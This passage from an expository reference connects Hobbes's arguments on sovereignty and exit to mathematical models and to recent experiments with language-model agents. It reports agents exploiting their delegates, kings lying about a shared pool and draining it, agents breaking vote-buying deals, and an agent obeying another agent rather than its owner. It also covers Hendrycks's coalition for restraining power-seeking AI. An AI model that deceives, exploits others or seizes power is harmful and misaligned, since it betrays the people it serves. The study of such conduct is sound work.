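Chapter 19, *Of the Severall Kinds of Common-Wealth by Institution*, contains a more basic argument. Hobbes says that if somebody else can limit a king's power, the king isn't the sovereign, because whoever can limit him stands above him. By this reasoning, if Ann's subjects could dismiss her, they would be the sovereign and she would be their minister, which is roughly what Jean Hampton thinks Hobbes's premises support. But a right to leave Ann is weaker than a right to dismiss her. If Ben leaves, Ann still rules Carl and Dora,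 and Ben has put no limit on what she may do to them. So the chapter 19 argument doesn't rule out individual exit, and Hobbes needs the practical argument that too many people would use it.

A ruler whom nobody can leave seems to have little reason for restraint. Hobbes replies in chapter 18 that the harm done by the worst government is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war, and that people see every small tax through "multiplying glasses". This answers someone who would prefer no government, but it is less convincing to someone who wants a government people can leave, unless such a government would soon collapse into war.

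Hobbes has a better reply in chapter 19, where he argues that a monarch's private interest is the same as the public interest, because no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor or too weak to fight. This gives Ann a reason not to ruin all her subjects, but a much weaker reason not to ruin Ben alone. If her subjects are equally productive, ruining him loses her an eighth of her revenue when she has eight subjects and a thousandth when she has a thousand. Hobbes admits that a monarch may take everything a subject owns to enrich a favourite, and calls this "a great and inevitable inconvenience", but adds only that assemblies do it too.

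### A model of merging and leaving

If submission is permanent and inherited, a population that keeps merging ends up permanently under one ruler. The following model, original to this reference, lets subordinates leave. Each independent agent initiates a merger with another at rate a, as long as another exists. Each subordinate leaves at rate s and becomes independent, taking any followers with it. A merger therefore reduces the number of independent agents by one, and a departure increases it by one, regardless of group size.

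Let P(k) be the long-run share of time with k independent agents out of n, and let x = s/a.

1. When there are k independent agents, and k is at least 2, mergers happen at a total rate of ka. When there are k − 1, the other n − k + 1 agents are subordinates, so departures happen at a total rate of (n − k + 1)s.
2. In the long run, the population must go from k to k − 1 as often as it goes from k − 1 to k. So P(k) × ka = P(k − 1) × (n − k + 1)s.
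3. Dividing both sides by ka gives P(k) = P(k − 1) × x(n − k + 1)/k. With nine agents, for example, P(2) = 4x × P(1).
4. Repeating this step from P(1) upwards gives P(k) = P(1) × C(n, k) × x^(k−1)/n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from n.
5. The shares must add up to 1. By the binomial theorem, the sum of C(n, k)x^k for k from 1 to n is (1 + x)^n − 1. Therefore

P(1) = nx / ((1 + x)^n − 1)

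The table applies this to nine agents, with *a* set to 0.087 per day. At that rate, nine agents that can't leave take about 21 days to come under one ruler.

| x | Average stay before leaving | Average unbroken period with one ruler | Share of time with one ruler | Average number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,149 days | 144 days | 96% | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 115 days | 14 days | 66% | 1.4 |
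| 0.5 | 23 days | 3 days | 12% | 3.1 |
| 1 | 11 days | 1.4 days | 2% | 4.5 |

There can therefore be a single ruler even when subordinates are free to leave, as long as they rarely do. When x is 0.1, each subordinate stays for nearly four months on average and the population still has one ruler about two thirds of the time. But with eight subordinates, one leaves about every two weeks.

The ruler may also change. Suppose Ben leaves Ann, and they are now the only two independent agents. If each is equally likely to concede when they next fight, Ben has an even chance of taking over the whole population, because Ann's followers would inherit her submission to him. A single departure is therefore much more dangerous to a ruler than losing one follower would suggest.

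The result depends on how rivals find each other. If each pair of independent agents merges at the comparable fixed rate of 0.085 per day, the last two take longer to merge. Nine agents with an average stay of 115 days then have one ruler only 49 percent of the time.

Population size matters even more. With x at 0.01, nine agents have one ruler 96 percent of the time, a hundred agents 59 percent, and a thousand agents less than 0.1 percent. Having one ruler is a strict standard in a large population because a single agent outside the group breaks it. In the population of a thousand, only about ten agents are independent on average, so 99 percent are still subordinate to somebody.

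### The right to leave and the willingness to use it

In this model, the outcome depends on how often agents leave, not on whether the rules permit it. A subordinate that is free to leave but never does has the same effect as one that can't.

Some language-model agents seem to keep the same ruler even when they are free to replace it. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had agents contribute to a common good under managers they could elect. When all the agents belonged to the same model family, the first elected manager stayed in power indefinitely. The agents may have been satisfied with the manager, or they may have judged it alike because their models were related.

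Other agents leave readily once they have somewhere to go. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports experiments in which agents belonged to one of three teams and could give up 3 of their 10 points to leave. When nobody mistreated them, no agent left on 13 of the models. When another team persecuted them, every agent left on three models, and between 30 and 72 percent did on several others. On some of these models, agents had never stated an intention to leave. Most of the agents that left joined the neutral third team. An open invitation from that team led between 24 and 80 percent of agents to leave even though nobody had persecuted them.

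These agents were leaving a team and had not submitted to a ruler. But the results suggest that even professed loyalty is poor evidence of acceptance when an agent cannot leave. They also suggest that the rate of leaving depends heavily on the alternatives, a dependence the merge-and-leave model ignores by keeping s constant.

In *Modelling the role of environmental circumscription in the evolution of inequality*, Perret and Currie (2023) model how much rulers can take when subjects compare alternatives. The model concerns early human societies, in which mountains, deserts or seas made it hard to leave a ruler. Each ruler takes the largest share of the subjects' surplus that won't make them move to a neighbouring group. If subjects lose nothing by moving, every ruler has to match the most generous neighbour, and the share taken falls everywhere to the lowest that any ruler takes.

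Even a small loss from moving eventually reverses this. Suppose a subject who moves loses 2.5 percent of what he would keep in the new group, and Ann lets her subjects keep 90 percent of their surplus. Carl can then let his subjects keep only 87.75 percent without any of them leaving. Ann can respond by reducing her subjects' share to about 85.6 percent, and so on. After 28 steps, subjects keep less than half of what they started with. In a simulation with 49 connected groups, the rulers ended up taking nearly everything after almost 1,000 updates per ruler. A larger loss from moving only made this happen sooner.

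Random errors slow the process. If one ruler takes too little by mistake, all its neighbours have to take less or lose subjects, whereas a ruler that takes too much by mistake has to back down. Perret and Currie find that with such errors, rulers take more on average when there are fewer groups or fewer connections between them. In the extreme case of a single ruler, subjects who leave can only live alone, so the ruler can take as much as it likes provided they remain slightly better off than they would be alone.

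### How large a group can hold its ruler to account

Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, ask when the prospect of losing a member stops a ruler from exploiting that member. Agents in their model may stay independent or voluntarily join a group to save money, which makes them more like Nozick's clients than Hobbes's conquered subjects. In each group, one member, the centre, makes the decisions, and the others are its delegates.

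Every group pays a fixed fee κ per round, which its m members (including the centre) share equally. An independent agent pays the whole fee. Each delegate also bears a cost ℓ for giving up control over its own decisions. Joining an honest centre is therefore worthwhile if κ/m + ℓ is no more than κ, which means

m ≥ κ / (κ − ℓ)

In the experiment, κ is 1 and ℓ is 0.6, so m must be at least 2.5, and the smallest worthwhile group has 3 members. In a group of two, a delegate would lose 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per round, more than the 1 it would lose alone.

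The centre can exploit any delegate by taking an amount d from it in each round. Membership is fixed for an epoch of L rounds, so the victim can't leave until the epoch ends. After every round, the interaction continues with probability δ. The victim notices and leaves at the end of the epoch with probability α, and nobody replaces it.

Suppose Ann is the centre and considers exploiting Ben from the start of an epoch. Her expected gain is

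d(1 + δ + ... + δ^(L−1)) = d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ)

If Ben leaves, Ann's share of the fee rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), an increase of κ/(m(m − 1)) in every later round. Her expected loss is

αδ^L × κ/(m(m − 1)) / (1 − δ)

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call a group accountable if the loss is at least as large as the gain. Rearranging gives

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / (d(1 − δ^L))

The left side grows with the size of the group, so the condition limits how large the group can be. In the experiment, d is 0.4, δ is 0.99, L is 5 and α is 1, which makes the right side about 48.5. A group of seven satisfies the condition (7 × 6 = 42), but a group of eight doesn't (8 × 7 = 56). In either group, Ann expects to gain about 1.96 by exploiting Ben. If he left, she would lose about 2.26 in a group of seven and 1.70 in a group of eight.

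Larger groups reduce the burden on everybody, but each member matters less to the centre. This is a problem for Hobbes's claim that a monarch shares the public interest, because the claim applies to the subjects as a group, while the centre's decision to exploit Ben depends on how much Ben alone is worth to it.

Dividing a population of 30 agents into groups of three to seven requires five to ten centres, so a single centre over all 30 would not be accountable. Such a centre could still exist, and its delegates might stay. An exploited delegate loses d on top of its other losses, but the rest are better off in a large group than alone and have no reason of their own to leave.

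The limit also depends on victims noticing that they have been exploited. If an exploited delegate has only a one-in-four chance of noticing and leaving, the largest accountable group falls from seven to four. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment with Chilean fishers that is consistent with this. The fishers often formed a single coalition of everybody when monitoring was cheap, but formed more and much smaller coalitions when there was no monitoring.

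### What happens as lock-in gets longer

A longer epoch gives the centre more rounds to exploit a delegate and postpones the loss. The smallest worthwhile group stays at three, because an honest centre is equally good for its delegates however long they are committed. The table keeps the other values from the experiment, and its last row is an additional calculation from the same formula.

| Rounds before anyone can leave | Largest accountable group | Number of centres for 30 agents, all in accountable groups |
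|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 to 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 to 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
| 20 | 3 | 10 |
| 50 | 2 | Impossible |

With a lock-in of 50 rounds, δ^L is about 0.605 and the right side of the condition is about 3.8. A group of two meets the condition, since 2 × 1 = 2, but a group of three doesn't, since 3 × 2 = 6. The largest accountable group is therefore two, which is smaller than the smallest worthwhile group. No group is both accountable and worthwhile once the lock-in reaches 35 rounds, and from 81 rounds even a centre with a single delegate isn't accountable.

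As the lock-in grows without limit, δ^L and the right side both approach zero, so no group of any size can satisfy the condition. This is close to Hobbes's case. His subjects regain their liberty if the sovereign can no longer protect them, but a sovereign who merely takes their property can usually still protect them, so the threat of departure gives him no reason to stop.

This result concerns only exit. In the model, a centre can take d from a delegate without reducing what it can take from that delegate later, so the model leaves out Hobbes's reason for restraint, that a king is weak when his subjects are poor. If exploitation reduced later revenue enough, a centre might hold back even though nobody could leave. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also mention audits, reputation and legal sanctions as ways to make larger groups accountable. But by the argument of chapter 19, an auditor with power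 over the ruler would be a sovereign above that ruler.

### Thirty agents that can leave

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents that used GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in OpenAI's GPT-6 family. Each run lasted 20 epochs of five rounds. Every agent's prompt told it to maximise its own total payoff and used the neutral term "alternative treatment" for exploitation. In five runs, one randomly chosen agent began as the centre for all the others. In the other five, all the agents began free, and the program picked one volunteer as the first centre, which others could join.

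Between epochs, exploited delegates had to leave. Centres could then step down, which released all their delegates, and any remaining delegates could stay or leave. Free agents could volunteer to become a new centre, and the program chose one volunteer at random. Those still free could join a centre or live alone. When a centre stepped down, its delegates didn't pass to another centre as they would under inherited submission, so centres could gain delegates only through each agent's own choice.

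None of the five populations that began under one centre stayed that way. All ten runs had epochs with at least two viable centres, meaning groups of three to seven members. This happened in 117 of the 200 epochs, or 117 of the 190 in which it was possible, since the first epoch of each run could have at most one centre. Groups repeatedly grew, exploited their members, lost them and formed again, and some reached 14 members, twice the accountable limit.

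However, a population of 30 can easily pass the test of having two viable groups, since the other 24 agents could be living alone or under one large centre. Agents that started under one centre spent only 24.6 percent of their time in groups of three to seven, and those that started free spent 29.2 percent. So the runs show that a single ruler's group easily breaks up under these rules, but they don't show agents settling into groups of an accountable size.

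Competition between centres also didn't help the delegates much. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured how much better off agents were than if they had all lived alone, then divided the total gain between centres and delegates.

| Outcome | Started under one centre | Started free |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs with several viable centres | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of delegates' time under exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
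| Centres' share of the gains | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Delegates' share of the gains | −4.4% | 8.1% |

A share above 100 percent means that the delegates were worse off as a group than if they had lived alone. This happened in four of the five runs that started under one centre and in none of those that started free. The pattern suggests that starting everyone under one ruler does lasting harm, but five pairs of runs are too few to establish this. Delegates did better with a free start in at least four of the five pairs, which would happen about 19 percent of the time if the start made no difference. The hundred epochs in each column don't add much certainty, because each epoch depends heavily on the one before.

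### Centres that expect replacements

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave the larger GPT-6 Sol the decisions Luna had faced, without showing it Luna's choices. Both models nearly always volunteered to be a centre, Luna in 96.5 percent of cases and Sol in 99.2 percent. But Sol started exploiting at least one more delegate in 41.8 percent of 1,988 matched decisions, compared with 31.8 percent for Luna. Sol's answers didn't affect what happened next, so the comparison can't show how a population of Sol agents would have developed.

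In groups of three to seven, where a centre should hold back according to the formula, Luna still started new exploitation in 21 percent of decisions and Sol in 31 percent. The models' written explanations suggest why. In the 440 cases where only Sol exploited, Luna mostly wrote about the higher fees that would follow from losing members, while Sol mostly wrote about newcomers or returning members who would fill the gap. Such explanations may not reflect what caused a decision, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out, but Sol's argument is a good one under these rules.

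The upper limit of seven assumes that a lost member is never replaced. Suppose instead that a replacement arrives after one epoch. In a group of three, Ann still expects to gain about 1.96 by exploiting Ben, but she loses only about 0.78 from his five-round absence. The largest accountable group then falls to two, which is below the smallest worthwhile size. In this case, the right to leave gives a centre almost no reason to restrain itself, even though every victim leaves.

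The simulation made replacement fairly easy. An agent that had left a centre couldn't rejoin immediately, but each time it later had to choose a group, it had a 50% chance of regaining that option. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues included this rule because permanent bans would gradually leave agents with no centres to join, and the population might break up for that reason alone. Real organisations do find new members, but the speed at which a centre recovers in the simulation depends partly on the chance the program sets, and a lower chance might have produced more restraint.

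Another limitation is that victims were required to leave. The runs therefore can't show whether agents would choose to leave an exploitative ruler, and some of the splitting that followed exploitation is a direct effect of the rule. This probably matters less than it seems, because an exploited delegate loses 1/m + 0.6 + 0.4 per round, always more than the 1 it would lose alone. A victim that expected the exploitation to continue would therefore want to leave anyway. The rule makes a difference mainly for victims that would have forgiven the centre or failed to work out that leaving was better.

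### Leaving together

The limit of seven also assumes that only the victim leaves. If all the delegates instead left for good whenever the centre exploited any of them, Ann would have no reason to exploit only some of them. In a group of 30, she would expect to gain about 57 by taking 0.4 from each of the 29 delegates until the epoch ended. Afterwards she would pay the whole fee herself instead of a thirtieth of it, at an expected cost of about 92, so she would do better to leave them alone.

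If every delegate is ready to leave, the condition becomes m ≤ κδ^L / (d(1 − δ^L)), and the largest accountable group grows from seven members to 48. One ruler over all 30 agents could then be accountable. But a long lock-in lowers the limit, which falls to three members if nobody can leave for 50 rounds.

But the other delegates have to give something up for Ben's sake. In a group of 30, a delegate whom Ann leaves alone loses about 0.63 per round, and it would lose 1 if it left. It has a selfish reason to leave only if it expects to be Ann's next victim, or if it expects so many others to leave that staying will no longer be worthwhile. Hobbes's subjects face a similar problem when they decide whether to keep obeying.

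The delegates would also have to know what Ann had done. In the runs by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, only the centre and the victim could see the exploitation, so nobody else could react to it. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* gives some reason to think that public exploitation would have a different effect. On every model, agents that watched their own team persecute a teammate identified less with the team afterwards, and the drop was about half as large as the victim's. However, agents that identify less with a group may still not give something up to leave it. A version of the simulation with public exploitation and voluntary exit would test whether bystanders leave too, and whether a single centre would treat its delegates better if it expected bystanders to leave.

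## What one dominant agent would mean for cooperation among AI agents

The threat of a mass departure might restrain a single ruler, but AI agents may not need a ruler if they can keep agreements in other ways. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI agents with partly conflicting aims can reach outcomes that benefit them all. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four social dilemmas, games such as the prisoner's dilemma where each agent gains by leaving cooperation to the others. In single rounds with nothing to support cooperation, the recent models nearly always defected. The paper treats such failures as a prominent safety risk, citing a 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Lewis Hammond and colleagues.

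### Peace and welfare

A dominant agent could help agents cooperate by punishing those that break their promises, which would make it safer for others to keep theirs. It could also settle disputes before they turn into fights. In the simulation by Dai and colleagues, robbery nearly stopped once there was one superior. But an agent strong enough to keep the peace can also take what others produce, and the centres studied by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues often took from their delegates even though the delegates could leave.

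Less fighting can leave most agents worse off, even when it raises total welfare. Suppose nine agents each produce 5 units of food a day and lose 2 of them to fighting, so each keeps 3. One agent then becomes dominant, ends the fighting, and takes 3 units a day from each of the other eight. The population now has 45 units a day instead of 27, but each of the eight subjects has only 2, which is 1 less than before.

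A single ruler is also a single point of failure. Suppose any ruler has a 5 percent chance of breaking down on a given day. If one agent rules everybody, there is a 5 percent chance that the whole population loses its ruler that day. If three rulers each have a third of the population and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 14 percent, but the chance that all three fail is 1 in 8,000. The average number of agents affected is the same in both cases, but with three rulers, some groups usually keep working when one ruler fails. Three copies of the same model may share a fault, however, and would then offer much less protection.

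### A king over a shared pool

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four LLM agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent can take up to $30 in multiples of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains.

When the agents have equal power, all four choose at the same time. The other versions give one agent more power:

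- A boss chooses last, after seeing what the other three have taken.
- A king also chooses last and can take everything that is left.
- A king who controls information can also lie to the others about the size of the pool before they choose.

Eleven models each played every version five times. The share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds was on average 34.5 percent lower with a boss than with equal agents, 72.7 percent lower with a king, and 87.3 percent lower with a king who could lie. The average fall across these three versions was 64.9 percent.

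The kings usually harmed themselves too. Suppose the three subordinates take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who also takes $15 earns $20 for the round and the pool refills, so twelve such rounds earn him $240. A king who takes all $75 earns $25 and ends the game. Hobbes argued that a monarch's private interest matches the public interest, which is roughly right here, but the kings usually didn't act on that interest. Misunderstanding the game doesn't alone explain this, because in a separate test of six models, every model chose the strategy with the higher long-term payoff at least 92 percent of the time.

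GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was an exception. Its groups survived all five runs under a king, as did those of Gemini-3.1-Flash. But the GPT-4o agents earned less with a king, averaging a total of $953 compared with $1,052 without one. In one run the paper details, the king took little until the last round, when there were no later rounds to protect, and then took a large share. When kings could lie about the pool, only three of GPT-4o's five groups survived, and its kings gave a false figure in all 40 rounds they played.

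The word "king" probably doesn't explain these results. When the researcher replaced the titles with neutral names for two of the models, GPT-4o still survived every run and GPT-4o mini still collapsed almost at once. Across the eleven models, the pool collapsed sooner when the leader took more (a strong correlation of −0.86), but this is less informative because taking more directly depletes the pool.

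These experiments test what an agent does with a right to take without limit, which is only one of the powers Hobbes gives a sovereign. They don't test Hobbes's sovereign itself, because the programmer appoints the king, the other agents don't submit to it, and it can't protect them or punish one that takes too much. A closer test would also let the king set a binding limit on what the others take, so that it could prevent overuse as well as cause it.

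### A manager who can punish

The game designed by Seyedin and colleagues gives one agent some of the powers the king lacks. In each round, five agents receive 20 tokens each and can contribute any number of them to a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends with 32 tokens. An agent that free-rides by contributing nothing while the others contribute everything ends with 45.6, which is 13.6 more.

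A manager sees what each worker contributed and has 10 tokens to spend on punishment. Each token spent takes 3 tokens from the punished worker. Five tokens are enough to make free-riding unprofitable for one worker, and the full budget is enough for two. If all four workers stop contributing and the manager splits the full budget equally among them, each loses 7.5 tokens and still gains by free-riding.

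The manager can do better by announcing an order. Suppose it promises to punish Ann first if she free-rides, then Ben, then Carl, then Dora. Ann and Ben should both contribute, because the budget always covers punishing at least two agents. If Carl can work this out, he will expect to be first in line for punishment if he free-rides, and Dora can reason in the same way. A manager that can punish only two agents could therefore control four, as long as they believe the announcement and reason this far. The manager also gains from enforcement, because punishing a worker costs it 5 tokens once, while a worker who returns to full contributions brings it 6.4 tokens every round.

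In the most striking result, Grok agents cooperated 16 percent of the time without a manager and 100 percent with one. Seyedin and colleagues attribute this to the manager's power to punish, but only the groups with a manager could communicate. In another of their experiments, communication alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5 to 95 percent. The same starting condition produced 16 percent cooperation in one experiment and 4.5 percent in the other, so the difference between 95 and 100 percent could easily be chance. Qwen agents cooperated 62 percent of the time with communication alone and between 56 and 76 percent with communication and a manager.

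Mixed groups provide better evidence that managers help. When five different models could communicate and had an elected manager, they cooperated at least 99 percent of the time. Without a manager, cooperation stayed at 99.5 percent in the one mixture that excluded Qwen but fell to between 80.5 and 90 percent in the five that included it. Each of these figures without a manager comes from only two runs. In another group without a manager, four Claude agents and one Qwen agent cooperated 99.5 percent of the time, so a large enough majority may sustain cooperation without an enforcer.

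The cooperation rate is also a poor measure of welfare, because any contribution above zero counts as cooperation. GPT-4o agents that could communicate scored 100 percent while contributing only half their tokens. Each ended a round with 26 tokens instead of the possible 32.

Having a manager created new problems. When the position came with a salary of 5 tokens a round, agents from every model family except GPT-4o offered private deals in exchange for votes. The parties kept only 18 percent of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from the vote to the promised reward. Voters broke 39 percent and managers broke 33 percent, much as Hobbes would expect of covenants that nobody enforces.

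Elections rarely removed a manager. Groups from a single model family kept the incumbent in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced it in only 4 of 48. An incumbent could win without majority support, because the candidate with the most votes won. Two votes out of five were enough if the other three agents each voted for someone else. Agents also couldn't leave the group, so those who disliked the manager could only try to outvote it.

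### Leaders without the power to command

An elected leader may be useful even if it can't punish anyone. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents managed a shared resource for up to six cycles. In each cycle, four candidates proposed policies and the other agents elected one candidate. The winner's policy guided the discussion, but each agent decided privately how much to harvest. Across all the experiments, groups with elected leaders had 55.4 percent higher welfare and survived 128.6 percent longer than groups without leaders.

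The table gives results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents whose prompts encouraged honesty. Welfare here means the group's total harvest. A prosocial leader weighs the group's reward as well as its own, while a competitive leader tries to get more than the others.

| Leadership | Group welfare | Cycles survived, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected leader | 179 | 4.5 |
| Permanent prosocial leader | 221 | 5.8 |
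| Permanent competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 |

The best permanent leader did better than elected leaders, and the worst did worse than no leader. This is a reasonable summary of the risk in having one dominant agent. Elections reduce the chance of being stuck with a bad leader, but they do worse when a permanent leader would have been good anyway. They also produced a less equal division of the harvest than a permanent prosocial leader did.

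The comparison with leaderless groups is less clear. In those groups, all the agents had neutral personalities, whereas half the agents in an eight-agent group with elections were candidates, some of them prompted to be altruistic or prosocial. Those agents often harvested little, which helps the resource last regardless of who wins the election. Testing a group with the same mix of personalities but no elections would separate the effect of elected leadership from the effect of personality.

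### A coalition against the strongest agent

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes an "AI Leviathan", named after Hobbes's book, that is meant to prevent any one agent from dominating. Cooperative AI agents band together, with help from humans, to restrain agents that exploit others or try to seize power. It is modelled on what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm calls a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the members of a human group combine against a would-be tyrant. Its members delegate power to it in exchange for protection and order. The arrangement resembles Hobbes's sovereign assembly more than his monarch.

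Hendrycks says such a coalition works only "as long as one agent is not stronger than the rest combined". Suppose Ann's strength is 5, Ben's is 3, and Carl and Dora have 2 each. The other three have 7 together, so they can restrain Ann, but they couldn't if her strength were 8. Hendrycks thinks this may be a serious problem because power and wealth are often highly concentrated.

Pairwise concessions could defeat the coalition even when it starts stronger. If Ann threatens Dora alone and Dora agrees to fight on her side, they have a combined strength of 7 against Ben and Carl's 5. The coalition therefore has to protect its weakest members before they make separate deals, even though each member would prefer that the others do the protecting. This danger would be greater if followers added to a leader's strength than it is in the simulation by Dai and colleagues, where only personal strength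 counts in a fight.

A coalition strong enough to restrain any AI agent might also be strong enough to act against humans. Hendrycks accepts this and argues that the AI Leviathan must not be fully independent of people. That may be hard to arrange because advanced AI agents might gain little from keeping humans involved. Hendrycks still finds it plausible that a group of agents with different goals would be less dangerous than one powerful agent.

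### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Agents can sometimes keep agreements without a ruler or a permanent coalition. Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of supporting cooperation, and the earlier game of peace and attack can illustrate them. In that game, each agent gets 2 from mutual peace and 1 from mutual attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 3 and the victim gets 0.

The agents could agree to a contract that requires any agent who attacks to pay 2 to the other. Attacking a peaceful agent would then be worth only 1, and keeping the peace with an attacker would be worth 2, so each agent would do better by keeping the peace whatever the other does.

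A mediator is a third party that agents can ask to act for them, and it announces its plan in advance. If both agents delegate to it, it keeps the peace for both, and if only one does, it attacks on that agent's behalf. An agent never loses by delegating, because it gets a payoff of 2 if the other delegates too and otherwise avoids being the only peaceful one.

Repetition deters attacks through the threat of retaliation. In the experiments, each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another. If Ann and Ben keep the peace until one of them attacks and then both attack forever, each expects 10 in total from lasting peace. Attacking in the first round brings 3, plus an expected 4 from the war that follows, for a total of 7. With reputation, agents change partners every round but can see how a new partner behaved before.

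The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that groups achieved, where 0 percent means everyone defects and 100 percent means everyone cooperates. For the third column, Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that scored best.

| Support for cooperation | Gain in a mixed population | Gain after users switch models | What agents have to rely on |
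|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% | Nothing |
| Reputation, with partners' past actions | 32% | Not calculated | An accurate record |
| Reputation, with more of the partners' history | 23% | Not calculated | A longer accurate record |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% | Meeting the same agent again |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% | A mediator that follows its announced plan |
| Contract | 80% | 100% | Someone who makes the agents pay |

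These results are encouraging because the agents had instructions to maximise their own scores, so cooperation didn't depend on goodwill. The agents also chose the terms themselves by each proposing a contract or a mediator and then voting on the proposals, and each agent could decline the winning one.

But a good total can still be divided unfairly. Under contracts, the version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 14 percent more of the possible gain than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude earned only 56 percent. Claude's figure varied widely between games, but an agent can evidently lose by agreeing to a contract as well as by yielding to a threat.

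Contracts have stronger theoretical support in some settings. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) studied reinforcement learning agents that can voluntarily agree to binding transfers of reward. They proved that every equilibrium is socially optimal if the agents can observe everything relevant and have a rich enough choice of contracts. In such an equilibrium, each agent's plan is its best reply to the others' plans at every stage of the game. The version used by Tewolde and colleagues guarantees less, because cooperation is an equilibrium but so is everyone rejecting the contract and defecting. They also point out that contracts which rule out bad equilibria can distribute the gains very unequally.

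The contracts in both studies are binding because the program carries out the payments, so the agents never face Hobbes's problem of creating a power that can make them keep their word. The studies show how well contracts work once an enforcer exists, but they don't explain where a population of agents with different owners would get one.

Still, this enforcer needs much less power than a sovereign. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) argues that contracts that only transfer rewards are easier to specify and enforce than those that dictate behaviour. In the game above, Ann and Ben could each deposit 2 with a third party before they start. The third party has to observe who attacked and pay out the deposits correctly. A dishonest third party can steal at most 4, whereas a ruler whom nobody may resist can take everything they have.

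Reputation needs even less force but more information. If Ann and Ben each accuse the other of attacking first, every later partner has to decide whom to believe. That may partly explain why reputation did so poorly in the experiments, although the agents had accurate records. They often wrote that they were unsure what new partners intended. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history.

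### Laws that software enforces

Agents could also write general rules instead of separate contracts. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a fishery for 12 rounds. They could propose laws as short computer programs, which software tested before a vote. If a majority approved a law, the software applied it every round. A law could limit catches, impose penalties, redistribute fish or expel an agent.

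When fish were plentiful, 52.5 percent of groups without laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 75 percent of groups with laws. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for making six comparisons.

Laws helped very little when the fishery could no longer feed everyone. In the harshest version, the sustainable catch fell to 28 fish a round, enough for only four agents at 7 fish each. Without savings, the group had to expel someone or let someone starve. Agents often proposed laws to expel a member but rejected nearly all of them, and only one group in 40 avoided starvation.

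Rehm then gave one agent the power to pass laws without a vote. Only 6 of 40 groups avoided starvation, which suggests that indecision was not the whole problem. That result may be a small improvement over majority rule, or it may be chance. When groups started with a shared reserve of 100 fish, 11 of 40 succeeded, and ten of those kept all five members. Extra reasoning before decisions also produced 11 successes, all of them by removing members. In this setting, concentrating power therefore helped less than a shared reserve or extra reasoning.

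The votes also make it harder to treat agreement as authorization, because agents may agree to a rule without giving much weight to what it will later do to one of them. When Rehm replayed votes on a law that would expel an agent, the law passed 8 percent of the time if the preview named the victim at once and 55 percent of the time if the removal would happen only in a later crisis. The difference remained when voters were given the full program, even though most of them described the removal in their own words.

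No agent has to enforce these laws, because no agent can disobey the software. But whoever can change the software could change the laws or stop applying them, and would then have more power than any agent in the fishery.

### What an AI agent may concede for its owner

The agents in these experiments can give away only their own tokens, food or fish, but an AI agent that buys goods or negotiates for a person can give away what belongs to that person. In Hobbes's terms, the person is the author and the AI agent is the actor, so a concession binds the person only if the person authorized the agent to make it.

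Suppose Ann authorizes her agent to buy office chairs for up to $500. Carl's agent, which controls the only available stock, demands $450 and a promise that Ann's agent will follow its instructions in all later purchases. Ann's agent agrees. Ann owes the $450 because her agent had authority to spend it, but the promise of obedience doesn't bind her. Ann's agent also already had a duty to follow her instructions, and Hobbes holds that an earlier covenant voids a later one that conflicts with it. If Carl's agent later submits to Dora's, Dora gains no authority over Ann's purchases, because Carl's agent had none to pass on.

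This reasoning concerns what Ann owes, but her agent might keep obeying Carl's agent anyway, and she might not notice until it has spent her money. She needs limits that her agent can't exceed, and the agents it deals with need a way to check those limits. She should also avoid vague instructions such as "do whatever is necessary", because Carl could argue that they cover almost any concession.

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a system with some of these features. It records the agents' transactions on a public blockchain and links every agent to a responsible human, who bears the penalties and receives the rewards for what the agent does. Humans write the basic rules, which agents can't change. Agents write more detailed contracts within those rules, and ordinary software carries out the contracts. Ruan and Zhang work for a blockchain foundation and, as Rehm points out, they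 report no completed evaluation.

They expect that if each agent is accountable to its owner and most owners are reasonable, the whole population will behave in line with human intentions. Accountability would help with unauthorized concessions, but it wouldn't guarantee this broader result, because in a social dilemma, agents that faithfully pursue their owners' interests can still produce an outcome that every owner dislikes. Hendrycks makes the same point when he distinguishes steering an individual AI agent from steering the system it belongs to. Ann can hold her agent responsible for spending too much, but not for a bad outcome that all the owners' agents created together.

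### Terms that concentrate power

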